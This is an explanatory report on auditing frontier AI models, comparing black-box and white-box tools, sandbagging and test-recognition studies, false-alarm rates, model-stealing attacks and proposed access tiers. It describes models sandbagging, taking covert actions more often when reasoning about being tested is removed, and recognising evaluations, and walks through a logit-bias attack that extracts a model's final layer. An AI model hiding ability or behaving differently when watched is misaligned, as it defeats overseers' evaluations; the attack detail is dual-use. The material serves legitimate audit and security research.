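Prompting works best on a model that explains its behavior truthfully. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) tested how much this matters by controlling whether a model's explanations were true. They trained 720 copies of a small Google model to answer yes-or-no questions that each contained ten facts. Each copy followed a hidden rule based on one to four of those facts. In one scenario, the model decided whether to break a safety policy, and the facts included how closely anyone was watching, whether logging was on and how risky the action was.

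A third of the models learned to explain the real rule behind their decisions, a third learned no explanations, and a third learned to give a confident explanation based on the wrong facts. An AI agent saw ten of a model's decisions, sometimes with the output of one tool, and had to predict its other decisions. When the explanations were true, an agent that prompted the model to finish the phrase "yes, because" did at least as well as every white-box method. When explanations were missing or false, gradient-based tools improved the predictions by 3 to 5 percentage points. Sparse autoencoders gave no reliable benefit.

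Zhong and colleagues also prove a limit on what any tool can add. Let *A* be the best accuracy that anyone could reach from the model's decisions and its explanation, and let *A′* be the best accuracy with the tool's output as well. Then

0 ≤ *A′* − *A* ≤ √(*I*/2),

where *I* is the information about the model's next decision that the tool provides and the auditor didn't already have, measured in a unit called nats. If *I* is zero, the tool adds nothing. If it is 0.02, the tool can raise the best accuracy by at most 10 percentage points. Real auditors don't make the best possible use of what they have, so a tool may still help them by pointing out something they overlooked. But in that case a better set of prompts could have helped them just as much, and a study that doesn't try those prompts will give the tool too much credit.

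Their analysis suggests that gradients did better because they show which facts would change the decision, while the other tools mostly showed which facts the model had read. An auditor wants to know what would change the decision, so access to activations doesn't help much if the available tools show only what the model read. The gains were small even though the rules were short and tidy, which is a bad sign for harder cases. However, the experiment used a very small model and existing sparse autoencoders, which may not have captured rules that the researchers added later.

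### Planted faults and natural ones

The way researchers plant a fault affects which tools find it. In AuditBench, the agent's average success rate across all tools was 51.3 percent on the easiest type of model and 22.2 percent on the hardest, although the hidden behaviours were the same. On the hardest type, no tool beat chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. In an early draft by Cywiński and colleagues, white-box tools did very well on the secret word because the models had trained on little else, which constantly biased their activations towards it. The advantage shrank when the researchers added ten times as much unrelated conversation to the training data.

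*AuditBench* therefore advises testing tools on models trained in many different ways, since nobody knows which resemble future models with real faults. *Would this change your answer?* (2026), which tests explanations of model behaviour, adds that a tool that succeeds on planted faults may not succeed on natural ones. Planted faults could be easier or harder to find than natural ones. Narrow training can leave traces that make a planted fault unusually easy to read from activations, but researchers also train these models to resist questioning, which a model with a natural fault may not have been trained to do.

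There is less evidence about faults that nobody planted. *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors* (2026) looked for bias by changing the activations that represent a concept in a model and checking whether its predictions changed. This often revealed substantial bias where a conventional test of inputs and outputs showed little. The result weakens Google's argument to the European Union that testing outputs is always the better way to check a system. However, the researchers confirmed the bias with a different black-box test, so an auditor who could see only outputs could have found at least some of it by running that test first.

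### Changing the model to test it

Deeper access has a clearer advantage when auditors retrain a model than when they read its activations. In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) used eight methods to remove knowledge of dangerous biology from a small Llama model, saving copies along the way for a total of 65 models. They then tried to restore the knowledge with eleven attacks, five that changed only the input and six that changed the model's activations or weights.

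One of the removal methods cut the model's score on the biology questions from 70 percent to 26 percent, about what guessing would give. The best input attack raised the score only to 28 percent, so an auditor limited to prompts would have concluded that the knowledge was gone. The best attack on the model itself raised it to 66 percent. Most of the knowledge was probably still there, because all the fine-tuning attacks used at most 128 examples and 16 training steps, which is very little for teaching a subject from scratch.

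The better of two fine-tuning attacks did at least as well as the best input attack on 64 of 65 models. It also did at least as well on 60 of them as a private attack from the UK AI Security Institute that most of the team had not seen. Fine-tuning is therefore a good way to get a cautious estimate of what a clever prompt might bring out, though the estimate was too low for five models. All of the models came from one small Llama model, and Che and colleagues warn that others may behave differently. Two of the input attacks also used gradients, so the comparison isn't strictly between black-box and white-box access.

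Retraining was also the most useful method in a game at the UK AI Security Institute, though the auditors still lost. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes five models, two of which had learned to sandbag, meaning to hide their ability on certain tests. Using prompts, transcripts and probes on the activations, the auditors classified one of the five correctly, missing one sandbagging model and labelling all three honest models as sandbagging. Once they could retrain the models, they classified two correctly, the same number as if they had labelled all five as sandbagging.

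Despite this poor score, training on a single correct answer restored the full ability of every sandbagging model. It sometimes improved the honest models as well, so better results after training didn't prove that a model had been hiding anything. But an evaluator who wants to know how dangerous a model could be may not need to know whether it was sandbagging, because fine-tuning gives a better measure of its ability either way.

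Auditors may also be able to use fine-tuning when they don't know what they are looking for. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) reports that training a limited part of a model on a small, fixed set of examples can bring out a hidden behaviour, even if the auditor doesn't know what triggers it and the examples don't closely resemble the behaviour. The method has not yet been compared with other auditing methods. If it does well, that will strengthen the case for giving evaluators access to fine-tuning.

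### Models that recognise a test

All these experiments assume that a model behaves in an audit as it would elsewhere. In the joint project on OpenAI's o3, covert actions rose from 13.2 to 24.2 percent when researchers removed the model's reasoning about being tested. When they inserted such reasoning, the rate fell from 24.5 to 18.6 percent, according to Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access to Maintain State of the Art* (2026).

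The two results together are stronger evidence than either alone, because the model behaved worse when its reasoning about being tested was removed and better when that reasoning was inserted. Removing it raised the rate of covert actions by 11 points, while inserting it lowered the rate by about 6. The two experiments also started from very different rates, so one isn't simply the reverse of the other. Apollo Research doesn't give the number of runs behind these percentages. They also come from stress tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, which Apollo Research's *A Science of Scheming* describes as "non-typical environments", so they don't show how often covert actions occur in everyday use.

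The figures for Claude Mythos Preview instead measure how often the model seemed to recognise a test at all. They come from its system card, the report on testing that a developer publishes with a model. Anthropic ran automated audits, excluded transcripts in which the scenario or instructions mentioned testing, and applied an early version of the natural language autoencoder at the start of each of the model's turns. The percentages are shares of those turns, not of conversations or tests.

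| What the researchers found | Share of turns |
|---|---|
| No sign that the model recognised a test | 83.0% |
| Signs too ambiguous to classify | 9.4% |
| Signs in the activations only | 6.5% |
| Signs in the written text only | 0.8% |
| Signs in both | 0.3% |

The usual comparison of 6.5 with 0.8 percent leaves out turns with signs of recognition in both the activations and the text. Including them, the activations showed recognition in 6.8 percent of turns and the text showed it in 1.1 percent. An auditor who read only the text would still have missed most of the turns that showed recognition.

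The table also shows that reading activations can't replace reading the text. The model wrote that it might be in a test in 1.1 percent of turns, and the tool found no clear sign of this in about three-quarters of them (0.8 percent of all turns). One likely reason is that the researchers looked at a single token before each reply, and the model may have become suspicious only while writing.

The rate also depends heavily on whether Anthropic's researchers count turns, conversations or full investigations. About 7 percent of turns showed unwritten signs that the model recognized the evaluation, but 28.7 percent of separate conversations contained at least one such turn. Most full investigations did too, though some of these ended with a conversation that discussed the evaluation openly.

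Recognising a test matters only if it changes what the model does. Anthropic saw no obvious difference in behaviour between the scenarios that caused the most unwritten recognition and the others. It also used steering on an earlier version of the model to suppress the activations linked to being tested. Misbehaviour rose moderately, mainly because the model became more willing to help with harmful requests. There was little effect on deception, power-seeking or self-preservation. Even with steering, the model misbehaved less than Claude Opus 4.6 did without it. Recognising tests therefore made this model look somewhat better than it was, but the experiment gave no sign that it was hiding a very different character.

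Other models may be harder to test. In May 2026, Apollo Research reported that Meta's Muse Spark showed the highest rate of evaluation awareness it had observed in any model. Evaluators who can only read text will find it increasingly hard to interpret good results from such models. This is a stronger reason for access to activations than the auditing games provide.

### False alarms

Interpretability tools can also flag problems that don't exist. In the sandbagging game, the team that built the models trained some of them to use double negatives, and this harmless habit set off the deception probes. One of the tools that Cywiński and colleagues used sometimes showed words for both genders when the model had learned only one. Anthropic calls its probe for evaluation awareness "somewhat noisy", and the probe's results agreed only weakly with the autoencoder's.

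AuditBench can't measure the problem of false accusations, because every model in it has a planted fault and the agent isn't penalized for nine wrong guesses if the tenth is right. A company would not invite back a real auditor who made ten accusations, nine of them false.

Some studies checked their tools on ordinary use. Anthropic looked at about 2,700 turns from its staff's programming work with Claude Mythos Preview, and the autoencoder showed signs of test recognition in seven of them, or 0.26 percent. In a similar check on Claude Opus 4.6, the tool flagged 2 of 50 programming conversations, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that both were about designing evaluations. Even at 0.26 percent, a service with 100 million turns a day would produce 260,000 daily flags. Anthropic also warns that the rate could be higher in real conversations where more is at stake.

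Auditors need to confirm what a tool flags, because most flags can be wrong even when the tool is accurate. As an invented example, suppose auditors scan 10,000 conversations, and the model is being deceptive in 50 of them. Their tool flags 90 percent of the deceptive conversations and 2 percent of the others. It will flag 45 deceptive conversations and 199 others, so only 18 percent of its flags will be right. On a test set in which half of the conversations were deceptive, 98 percent of the same tool's flags would be right. A good result on a benchmark with many planted faults therefore doesn't show that most flags will be right in ordinary use.

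Now suppose the auditors check each flag with a different method, which confirms 80 percent of the true flags and 5 percent of the false ones. They will be left with 36 deceptive conversations and about 10 innocent ones, so 78 percent of the confirmed flags will be right. But the check also rejects some true flags, so the auditors will have missed 14 of the 50 deceptive conversations by the end. The check works this well only if the two methods make different mistakes, and two tools that read the same activations may both react to the same double negative.

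A case from the audit of Claude Opus 4.6 shows how such a check can work. Anthropic's researchers gave the model a sum whose answer was 491 and a calculator rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 and didn't mention that the calculator had disagreed. The autoencoder's descriptions contained references to deception, which a hasty auditor might have reported as proof of lying. But Fraser-Taliente and colleagues noticed that these references appeared only at the answer. If the model had been planning to deceive, they would have appeared earlier. The researchers then used a separate method to trace which internal features had produced the answer, and found that the model had worked out 491 before it called the calculator and had relied more on its own result than on the calculator's.

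## Security research on what access can leak or enable

If outsiders can examine a model, someone may steal the model or its design, weaken its safeguards, or learn how to attack it from the auditors' findings. Security researchers have studied all three dangers, but mostly in cases where the attacker was a customer, employee or hacker rather than an evaluator.

### How logits gave away part of a model

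Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) gave the clearest demonstration of theft in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*. They extracted the final layer of two OpenAI models with ordinary paid queries and no special access.

In its last step, a language model multiplies a list of numbers, called the hidden vector, by a large matrix of weights to get the logits, one for each token in the vocabulary. The hidden vector is much shorter than the list of logits. Meta's first Llama models, for example, produce 32,000 logits from hidden vectors of 4,096 to 8,192 numbers. The logits therefore can't vary independently, and anyone who collects enough of them can work out the length of the hidden vector. This length is called the model's width, and companies keep it secret because it often indicates the size of the whole model.

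Suppose a model has a vocabulary of five tokens and a hidden vector of two numbers, *a* and *b*. Its matrix gives "tea" the logit *a*, "coffee" *b*, "milk" *a* + *b*, "water" 2*a* + *b* and "juice" *a* − *b*. Three prompts might produce these logits:

| Prompt | Hidden vector (secret) | tea | coffee | milk | water | juice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (3, 1) | 3 | 1 | 4 | 7 | 2 |
| 2 | (1, 2) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | −1 |
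| 3 | (5, 0) | 5 | 0 | 5 | 10 | 5 |

An outsider who sees only the logits can tell that there are two hidden numbers, because the logits for every other prompt are some combination of those for prompts 1 and 2. For example, doubling the logits for prompt 1 and subtracting those for prompt 2 gives exactly the logits for prompt 3. If there were three hidden numbers, a third prompt's logits would almost never be such a combination. The outsider can also see that the logit for "milk" is always the sum of those for "tea" and "coffee". Rules like this narrow down the possible matrices but can't identify the exact one, because a model with hidden numbers twice as large and matrix entries half as large would produce the same logits.

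With a real model, the attacker collects logits for more prompts than there are numbers in the hidden vector, then counts how many of the lists of logits are independent of one another. Rounding errors make this count inexact, so Carlini and colleagues looked for the point where the remaining differences dropped sharply. They tested the attack on six open-weight models of known width, and the result was off by at most one for five of them. The exception was GPT-2 Small, which has 768 hidden numbers. The attack gave 757, and the researchers then found that the model effectively uses only 757.

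No commercial service the researchers knew of showed users all the logits. However, OpenAI's service gave the log-probabilities of the five most likely tokens and let users add a bonus to the logits of tokens they chose (called logit bias). A large bonus pushed any token into the top five. The researchers could then subtract the bonus to learn how that token's original logit compared with the top token's, and repeat this for the whole vocabulary.

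OpenAI gave permission for the tests. The researchers extracted the final layer of its older models ada and babbage for about $4 and $12, and found that their widths were 1,024 and 2,048. They also found the widths of two GPT-3.5 models, for about $200 and $800. OpenAI confirmed the GPT-3.5 widths but asked the researchers not to publish them. Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024) independently discovered the same weakness. Their paper, *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, estimates GPT-3.5's width at about 4,096.

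The stolen layer is a small part of a model. In the 65-billion-weight Llama model, an 8,192 by 32,000 matrix would hold about 0.4 percent of the weights. The researchers' blog post, also called *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), says the attack probably can't extend to the whole model, because the earlier layers include steps that aren't simple multiplication.

The researchers notified the affected companies of the attack in December 2023. Google and then OpenAI responded by limiting queries that combine log-probabilities with logit bias, which makes the attack much more expensive but not impossible. Anthropic had never offered logit bias, so its models were not vulnerable. *From Models to Services* (2026), a survey of attacks on hosted models, cites the episode as evidence that an interface's design directly affects how well a model stays secret.

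This kind of leak is still possible when providers restrict log-probabilities. Carlini and colleagues already had slower methods that used only logit bias and the token the model produced. *Logit Leakage through Floating-Point Bias Addition* (Chen and Gong, 2026) describes an attack that uses the tiny rounding errors that occur when a computer adds the bias to a logit. Bias-based attacks normally reveal only the differences between logits, but this one can also reveal their actual values, with at most 52 queries for a pair of logits under the paper's assumptions. Chen and Gong tested it on public models, and in a separate experiment they extracted the complete output layer of a small one. They also describe a way to reorder the arithmetic that would hide the actual values.

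An evaluator with grey-box access can find the width without such tricks, either by calculating it from the full logits for a few thousand test questions or by counting the numbers in an activation vector. A company can't realistically hide the width from these evaluators, so it has to rely on a contract that forbids them to reveal it. If they need only a few logits, though, the company could return them for a short, fixed list of tokens, such as "yes" and "no". This doesn't reveal the width as long as the list has fewer tokens than the hidden vector has numbers. *Can Watermarking Techniques Help Prevent LLM Model Stealing?* (2026) proposes altering the logits slightly instead, but this could also make an evaluator's measurements less accurate.

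### Copying the model or the recipe

Keeping the weights on the company's servers doesn't guarantee they stay secret. According to Casper and colleagues, giving auditors a small subset of the weights is unlikely to pose a serious risk, but other data, such as the products of weights and activations, may let someone reconstruct the weights. A company that offers access to internals therefore has to consider both whether each answer looks harmless and what an evaluator could calculate from all the answers together.

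*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* favours black-box access partly because it can ease fears about trade secrets. It does lower the risk, but Carlini and colleagues found the widths of OpenAI's models with black-box access alone. Distillation, which means training a new model on another model's answers, doesn't require internals either. In 2025, OpenAI said that the Chinese company DeepSeek may have distilled OpenAI's models through their ordinary interface. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a report from the British defence think tank RUSI, uses this as its main example of model theft.

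Competitors may also want to know how a company trains its models, and an evaluator can carry that knowledge away without copying a file. Charnock and colleagues warn that evaluators who work for several companies could pass on such knowledge without meaning to. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI worried that evaluators working inside their offices would take secrets to rivals. Measures under discussion included having company staff observe the evaluators and stopping anyone from working inside two companies at once. Both would protect secrets but could weaken the audit. Employees may be less frank with an evaluator while a colleague is watching, and the second measure could limit evaluators' experience across companies, which is one of the main things contracted evaluators offer.

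### Weakened safeguards

An outsider who can change a model's weights could remove its safeguards or plant a hidden fault. Hurel and colleagues distinguish this from a jailbreak, a prompt that gets around a model's safety training without changing the model. A jailbreak's effect ends with the session, while altered weights affect everyone who uses that copy. Evaluators rarely need to change the copy that customers use. If they fine-tune a separate copy and the company deletes it afterwards, a planted fault can't reach the public. The remaining danger is that somebody misuses or steals the copy before it is deleted.

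Interpretability is dual use because knowledge of how a model represents refusal can also help someone remove that refusal. Read-only access doesn't let anyone change a model, but Hurel and colleagues warn that it can help attackers target the model's safeguards more precisely.

Access can also be dangerous when evaluators see no internals. To measure a model's capabilities, they sometimes use a "helpful-only" version, which has not been trained to refuse harmful requests. Charnock and colleagues classify this as black-box access, but they point out that a malicious evaluator could use such a model to help with a cyberattack. An evaluator who can read one layer's activations in a model that still refuses harmful requests has deeper access but would find the model much less useful for causing harm. A company that sorts evaluators only by depth of access would wrongly treat this second evaluator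 as the greater risk.

### Findings that help an attacker

Auditors produce material that attackers would want, such as prompts that get past a filter or notes on where a safety classifier fails. Charnock and colleagues add that test transcripts might contain hazardous details about specific pathogens. Much of this material comes from black-box testing, so limiting evaluators to outputs wouldn't remove the danger.

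Security researchers usually handle dangerous findings through coordinated disclosure, in which they tell the company, give it time to fix the fault, and then publish. Carlini and colleagues did this, allowing the standard 90 days. They argued that keeping the weakness secret would not have protected anyone for long because attackers were likely to find it too. Finlayson and colleagues discovered it independently, which supports that argument.

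Coordinated disclosure works less well when the problem can't be fixed. A company can change an interface within weeks, but a description of how to make a pathogen more dangerous remains dangerous whatever the company does to its model. In such cases, Charnock and colleagues suggest redacting details that aren't essential to the result, or giving the full report only to evaluators with strong security.

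Companies could also use security as a reason to hide embarrassing results. The security risks listed by Charnock and colleagues include the reputational damage a company would suffer if worrying behaviour by its model became public. Revealing such behaviour is often the purpose of an audit, even though it harms the company. A person with knowledge of past dealings with the companies told Reuters that information the companies regard as trade secrets can overlap with what outsiders need to judge a model's risk, and that this can lead to arguments and redactions. Before removing a passage, a company should therefore have to explain how an attacker or competitor could use it.

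### The RUSI matrix

Hurel and colleagues have made the most systematic attempt to match kinds of access with kinds of danger. They define seven risk categories:

- **Model theft:** someone obtains a working copy of the model.
- **Capability reconstruction:** someone learns enough about its training to build a similar one.
- **Model manipulation:** someone alters the model itself.
- **Jailbreak or safety bypass:** someone gets around its safeguards without altering it.
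- **Accidental exposure:** someone reveals sensitive information by mistake.
- **Credential compromise:** someone steals an evaluator's login.
- **Access persistence:** an evaluator's access continues after it should have ended, and someone exploits it.

They treat weaponisation, the use of a model to cause real harm, as a possible outcome of the others. Their summary counts six types of access, but the matrix itself has eight rows. These are its ratings for the first five categories, with a dash where Hurel and colleagues gave none:

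| Type of access | Theft | Reconstruction | Manipulation | Jailbreak | Accidental exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queries and outputs | Medium | Low | – | High | Low |
| Reading internals | High | Medium | – | Medium | High |
| Changing internals | Medium | – | High | High | Medium |
| Configuration, such as system prompts | – | – | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Training data | – | High | Medium | Low | High |
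| Evaluation data and results | – | Medium | Low | Medium | High |
| Tools and connected systems | – | – | – | Medium | – |
| Computing infrastructure | Medium | Low | Medium | Low | Medium |

A high rating means the attack would be significantly harder without that type of access. A medium rating means the access meaningfully helps the attacker, and a low rating means it helps only a little or indirectly.

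These definitions matter for reading the jailbreak column, where sending queries has a high rating and reading internals only a medium one, even though reading internals is the deeper form of access. An attacker has to send text to a model to jailbreak it, while seeing the internals only makes the attack easier. For a company deciding whom to admit, the order of added risk is nearly the reverse. Any customer can already send queries, so an evaluator who does the same adds little, while one who reads internals gains an advantage that customers don't have.

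The high rating for theft by reading internals is based on the possibility of copying the weights directly, but the same row also covers activations. An evaluator who reads activations through an interface and never handles the weights can't steal the model this way, so the rating doesn't justify withholding activations.

The matrix is based on expert judgement rather than a count of incidents. It came from three online workshops between October and December 2025, and 39 experts contributed to the project, including people from AI companies, evaluators and government. Hurel and colleagues call their ratings indicative, say that some of the threats are hypothetical, and recommend checking the ratings against real incidents. They considered only closed models, and only access by evaluation companies and independent researchers, not by regulators. Google supported the project, although the report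 doesn't necessarily represent its views. A company that may have to give evaluators access has an interest in how dangerous those evaluators appear, which is another reason to check the ratings.

They also propose controls and assign responsibility for each. The developer handles all the technical controls, such as logins that expire automatically, hardware security keys and secure enclaves (protected areas of a computer where evaluators can work with the weights without exporting them). The developer and the evaluator share most of the procedural and contractual controls, including keeping session logs, screening staff, promptly reporting any breach and destroying data afterwards.

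The report's summary mentions controls assigned to evaluators, but the table assigns none to evaluators alone. This is a strange omission, since only an evaluator can secure its own offices and laptops. The table also has no row for model manipulation, even though Hurel and colleagues consider changing a model's internals the riskiest type of access. They recommend sandboxed (isolated) fine-tuning but list it under jailbreaks.

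### How much risk evaluators add

Most of the incidents Hurel and colleagues use to illustrate their categories didn't involve evaluators. A customer used Anthropic's Claude to develop ransomware. US prosecutors charged a former Google employee with stealing trade secrets about the company's AI computing systems. Hackers stole login tokens from Salesloft, a company whose chatbot connects to its customers' sales records. The creator of WormGPT, a chatbot for criminals, built it on an open-weight model.

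The closest case to a leak by evaluators happened in early 2023, when Meta gave its first Llama model to approved outside researchers without restricting their access to the weights. The complete weights soon appeared on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) warns that leaks become both more likely and harder to trace as more people get access. If each recipient has a 1 in 1,000 chance of leaking the file, the chance of a leak is 2 percent with 20 recipients and 63 percent with 1,000. This is a strong argument against handing out copies, but a much weaker one against access through an interface, because those users have no file to pass on.

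None of these works documents a case in which a contracted evaluator leaked a model's weights or a company's secrets, and Charnock and colleagues consider such leaks unlikely. In the nearest recent incident, in April 2026, a small group gained the use of a model, but not access to its internals. The model was Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had restricted because of its hacking abilities. Fortune (2026) reported that one member of the group worked for an Anthropic contractor, and that the group used data stolen earlier from the training startup Mercor to guess where to find the model. Anthropic found no evidence that the breach had affected its core systems, according to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model*. OpenAI has dismissed researchers over alleged sharing with METR, but that allegation concerns OpenAI's own staff.

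The lack of documented leaks is only weak evidence that evaluators are safe. Few evaluators have had deep access, and Hurel and colleagues note that companies disclose little about security incidents. Even if 30 evaluations with deep access had all ended without a leak, the true leak rate could still be nearly 10 percent per evaluation.

Employees already have this access, and Casper and colleagues suggest that they may be more likely than auditors to pass on know-how, since AI companies regularly recruit researchers from one another. But Casper and colleagues also doubt that, without supporting laws, companies could enforce security rules on outside auditors as reliably as on employees. A company can promote or dismiss an employee, but its main sanction against an evaluator is to end the evaluation, which would look like an attempt to silence a critic.

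Hackers are a threat whether or not a company gives evaluators access. *Frontier AI Auditing* reports that thieves have stolen research secrets from at least two leading AI companies, and that other thefts have probably gone unreported. It also describes companies that protect their products well but their trade secrets badly. Giving a careful evaluator access adds little risk when a company's own defences are this weak.

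That argument weakens as companies improve their security. Suppose, for illustration, that hackers have a 5 percent chance each year of stealing a company's weights directly, and a separate 0.5 percent chance of stealing them through an evaluator's account. The evaluator's access raises the total risk from 5 to about 5.5 percent. If the company then cuts the direct risk to 0.1 percent, the total is about 0.6 percent, and most of it comes from the evaluator. Evaluators with this kind of access therefore need security as good as the company's. Hurel and colleagues recommend checking an evaluator's security before granting access, which may be expensive for small interpretability firms and university groups.

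Open-weight models are the most important comparison for judging dual-use risk. Anyone can study how these models represent refusal, and a criminal who wants a model that never refuses can start with one, as the creator of WormGPT did. Letting an interpretability researcher examine a closed model of similar ability through an interface therefore adds very little to what criminals can already do.

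The comparison fails for a closed model with a dangerous capability that no open-weight model has. If someone stole such a model or removed its safeguards, criminals would gain an ability they couldn't get elsewhere. Open-weight models also don't reveal how a closed model was trained or how its filters work. A company can therefore have good reasons to restrict access to its most capable models, especially permission to change them. But if the best open-weight models are just as dangerous as the company's model, the company can't cite misuse as a reason to deny evaluators access to activations. It has to argue that access would expose trade secrets.

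## Proposed access tiers and what codes and laws require

Researchers have proposed several scales for deciding how deep each evaluator's access should go and on what grounds a company may refuse it. Some grade access by how dangerous the model is, others by how certain the result has to be or by who is requesting it. Laws and official codes are less specific. The EU's code names activations and gradients, but with a large qualification, and US rules mostly leave the depth of access to the company.

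### Three dimensions and three levels

Charnock and colleagues published the most detailed access scale in January 2026, which covers outside tests of dangerous capabilities such as help with weapons or hacking. They separate three things a developer can give an evaluator: access to the model, information about it, and time.

Model access ranges from none before release to full white-box access. A company can also disclose information about the training data, the set-up in which customers will use the model, its own tests, and its safeguards, in each case minimally, substantially or comprehensively. For the company's own tests, minimal disclosure means only making assertions, such as saying that the evaluators' findings don't contradict its own. Comprehensive disclosure means handing over full reports and transcripts.

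Some outside evaluators had a week or less to test Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Evaluators with three weeks or less usually have to rely on existing tests, because they don't have time to design new ones or rerun those that fail. A longer evaluation takes more of the developer's staff time and may delay the release. The model may also change so much during the evaluation that customers never use the version the evaluators tested.

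A developer can partly make up for giving evaluators less of one resource by giving them more of another. Suppose a model has a 2 percent chance of answering "yes" to a dangerous request. An evaluator would need about 3,000 replies to measure that chance to within half a percentage point, but could read it immediately from the log-probabilities. Extra documents, however, are of little use to evaluators who have no time to read them.

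Charnock and colleagues argue that the dimensions of access can't fully replace one another. They say a hidden trigger in a model may be very hard to find through its outputs, even for someone who has the whole training set. But in Lamerton and Roger's experiment, a monitor found planted examples in the training data after output tests had found nothing, so the claim is too strong as a general rule.

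Their three access levels combine the dimensions, and each level includes everything in the one before it:

| | AL1 | AL2 adds | AL3 adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model access | Outputs, chain of thought, versions saved during training, a helpful-only version, safety filters switched off | Fine-tuning on the evaluator's own data, choice of sampling method, log-probabilities, the filters' responses | Full activations, gradients and logits, fine-tuning with a custom loss function, the filters themselves |
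| Information | Topics in the training data, system prompt, assertions about internal tests, how the safeguards work and perform | Tool and sampling settings, detailed test methods | Contents of the datasets, full internal reports and transcripts, filter thresholds, staff access rules |
| Time | At least 20 business days | No extra minimum | More than 20 business days |
| Suggested for | Minor updates and low-risk models | Significant jumps in capability | Step changes in capability, or release decisions that depend on the result |

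(A loss function is the formula that training tries to minimise. An evaluator who can choose it can train the model towards a goal of their own.)

The levels' short descriptions don't quite match their contents. Charnock and colleagues call AL2 "grey-box" and elsewhere count some activations as grey-box access, but AL2 includes none, so an evaluator can't run a probe below AL3. A small interpretability firm would therefore have little to offer at AL2 that other evaluators couldn't. Charnock and colleagues also say AL2 allows longer evaluations than AL1, although both have the same 20-day minimum. AL2 is also supposed to provide "substantial" information, but it requires no more about training data than AL1 does, because no leading company was known to have disclosed more.

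The last of these oddities shows that Charnock and colleagues drew the lines largely according to what companies had already done. OpenAI had offered fine-tuning and log-probabilities by 2023, so these went into AL2, which they consider clearly within reach. No outside evaluator was known to have tried white-box methods on a closed model, so those went into AL3. This is a sensible way to describe current practice but a poor way to decide what evaluators need, because a company that has never granted a type of access would then have a reason not to start.

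### Placing one evaluator

An invented case shows how the levels work. Larkfield, a six-person firm, builds probes to detect sandbagging, which is when a model hides its ability in tests. A developer is about to release a model that seems much better at biology than its predecessor but did surprisingly badly on questions about viruses. The developer asks Larkfield whether the model is sandbagging.

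Larkfield first looks at the model's risk. A significant jump in capability points to AL2, and a developer's plan to base its release decision on Larkfield's answer points to AL3. Only the developer knows how much weight it will give the answer, so Larkfield has to ask.

Larkfield's probes read activations, so they also require AL3 access. If the developer refuses to grant it, Larkfield can use AL2 access to fine-tune the model on a few correct answers and see whether its score jumps. Fine-tuning worked better than probes in the UK AI Security Institute's sandbagging game.

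Larkfield then lists the information it needs: the system prompt, which might contain an instruction to avoid the subject, and the developer's own results on the same questions. AL1 provides the prompt but only assertions about the results. Larkfield needs AL3 to get the full reports.

Time comes last. Twenty business days is four working weeks, and the developer plans to release the model in three.

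Suppose the developer offers activations, the system prompt and 15 business days, but no description of its safeguards. This falls short of AL1, which requires 20 days and information about safeguards, even though Larkfield can see activations, which AL2 doesn't include. Charnock and colleagues tell readers to treat their taxonomy as a menu, so such a mixture is fine, but no single level describes it. Larkfield should report its model access, information and time separately, so that readers don't take "below AL1" to mean that it saw only outputs.

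None of these steps involved checking who Larkfield is, whether it is competent or whether it can keep information confidential. Charnock and colleagues grade the access but leave the choice of evaluator to others.

### Levels of assurance and licensed auditors

*Frontier AI Auditing*, by Miles Brundage and colleagues, instead grades audits by how confident people can be in the result. It proposes four AI Assurance Levels:

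| Level | Length | Access to models | Who audits | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Outputs, chain of thought and logits | One organisation or a small team | $300,000–600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Grey-box, with all safeguards removable | Accredited organisations, sometimes with specialist subcontractors | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | White-box, for all models | Several accredited auditors, whom the company doesn't pay | Several million dollars a year |
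| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Weights, training data and deployment settings, with tamper-evident logs | Several independently chosen teams, probably with government involvement | Several million dollars a year |

At AAL-1, auditors take most of the company's statements on trust. They might report, for example, that they found no evidence in three weeks that a system can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. At AAL-2, they repeat some of the company's tests and can catch carelessness or cherry-picked results, but probably not a sustained deception. AAL-3 should expose most deception. AAL-4 is for situations in which the parties don't trust each other, such as an agreement on AI safety between the United States and China. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 for leading AI companies in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced ones. In January 2026, they thought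 AAL-2 would be feasible by the middle of the year, and AAL-3 perhaps by early 2027 if investment began soon.

AL1 and AAL-1 have similar names but differ. For example, AAL-1 includes logits and AL1 doesn't. More importantly, an audit reaches a higher assurance level by covering more of the company as well as by examining a model in more depth. Brundage and colleagues warn of "portfolio blindness", in which auditors examine the best-behaved product and miss a riskier model that the company uses internally. White-box access to a single model therefore doesn't amount to high assurance, because Larkfield could have every activation of that model and still be able to say almost nothing about the company.

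Brundage and colleagues also want an accreditation system in which auditors first show basic competence in AI systems, audit methods and ethics, and can then earn endorsements in specialities such as biosecurity or alignment. People without accreditation could still fill limited roles, such as technical analysis. Graduate students and other academics could get extra training and paid audit work, because the field can't grow quickly enough without them.

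A body modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which oversees the auditors of US listed companies, would supervise the auditors. It would set standards, fine auditors and withdraw accreditation. To check the quality of an audit, it could have a second auditor repeat it with the same access. This would test the audit much better than inspecting the first auditor's paperwork, but the company would have to give access to the model's internals twice.

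The most useful part of the proposal by Brundage and colleagues is how it handles refusals. If a company withholds access without a good reason, auditors should count that against it in their conclusions, as financial auditors already do. The company could still refuse, but it would get a worse report. This works only if the company can't suppress the report or hire a more lenient auditor, so the proposal also includes standard contract terms to prevent companies from shopping for lenient auditors.

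### Sufficient access and equal access

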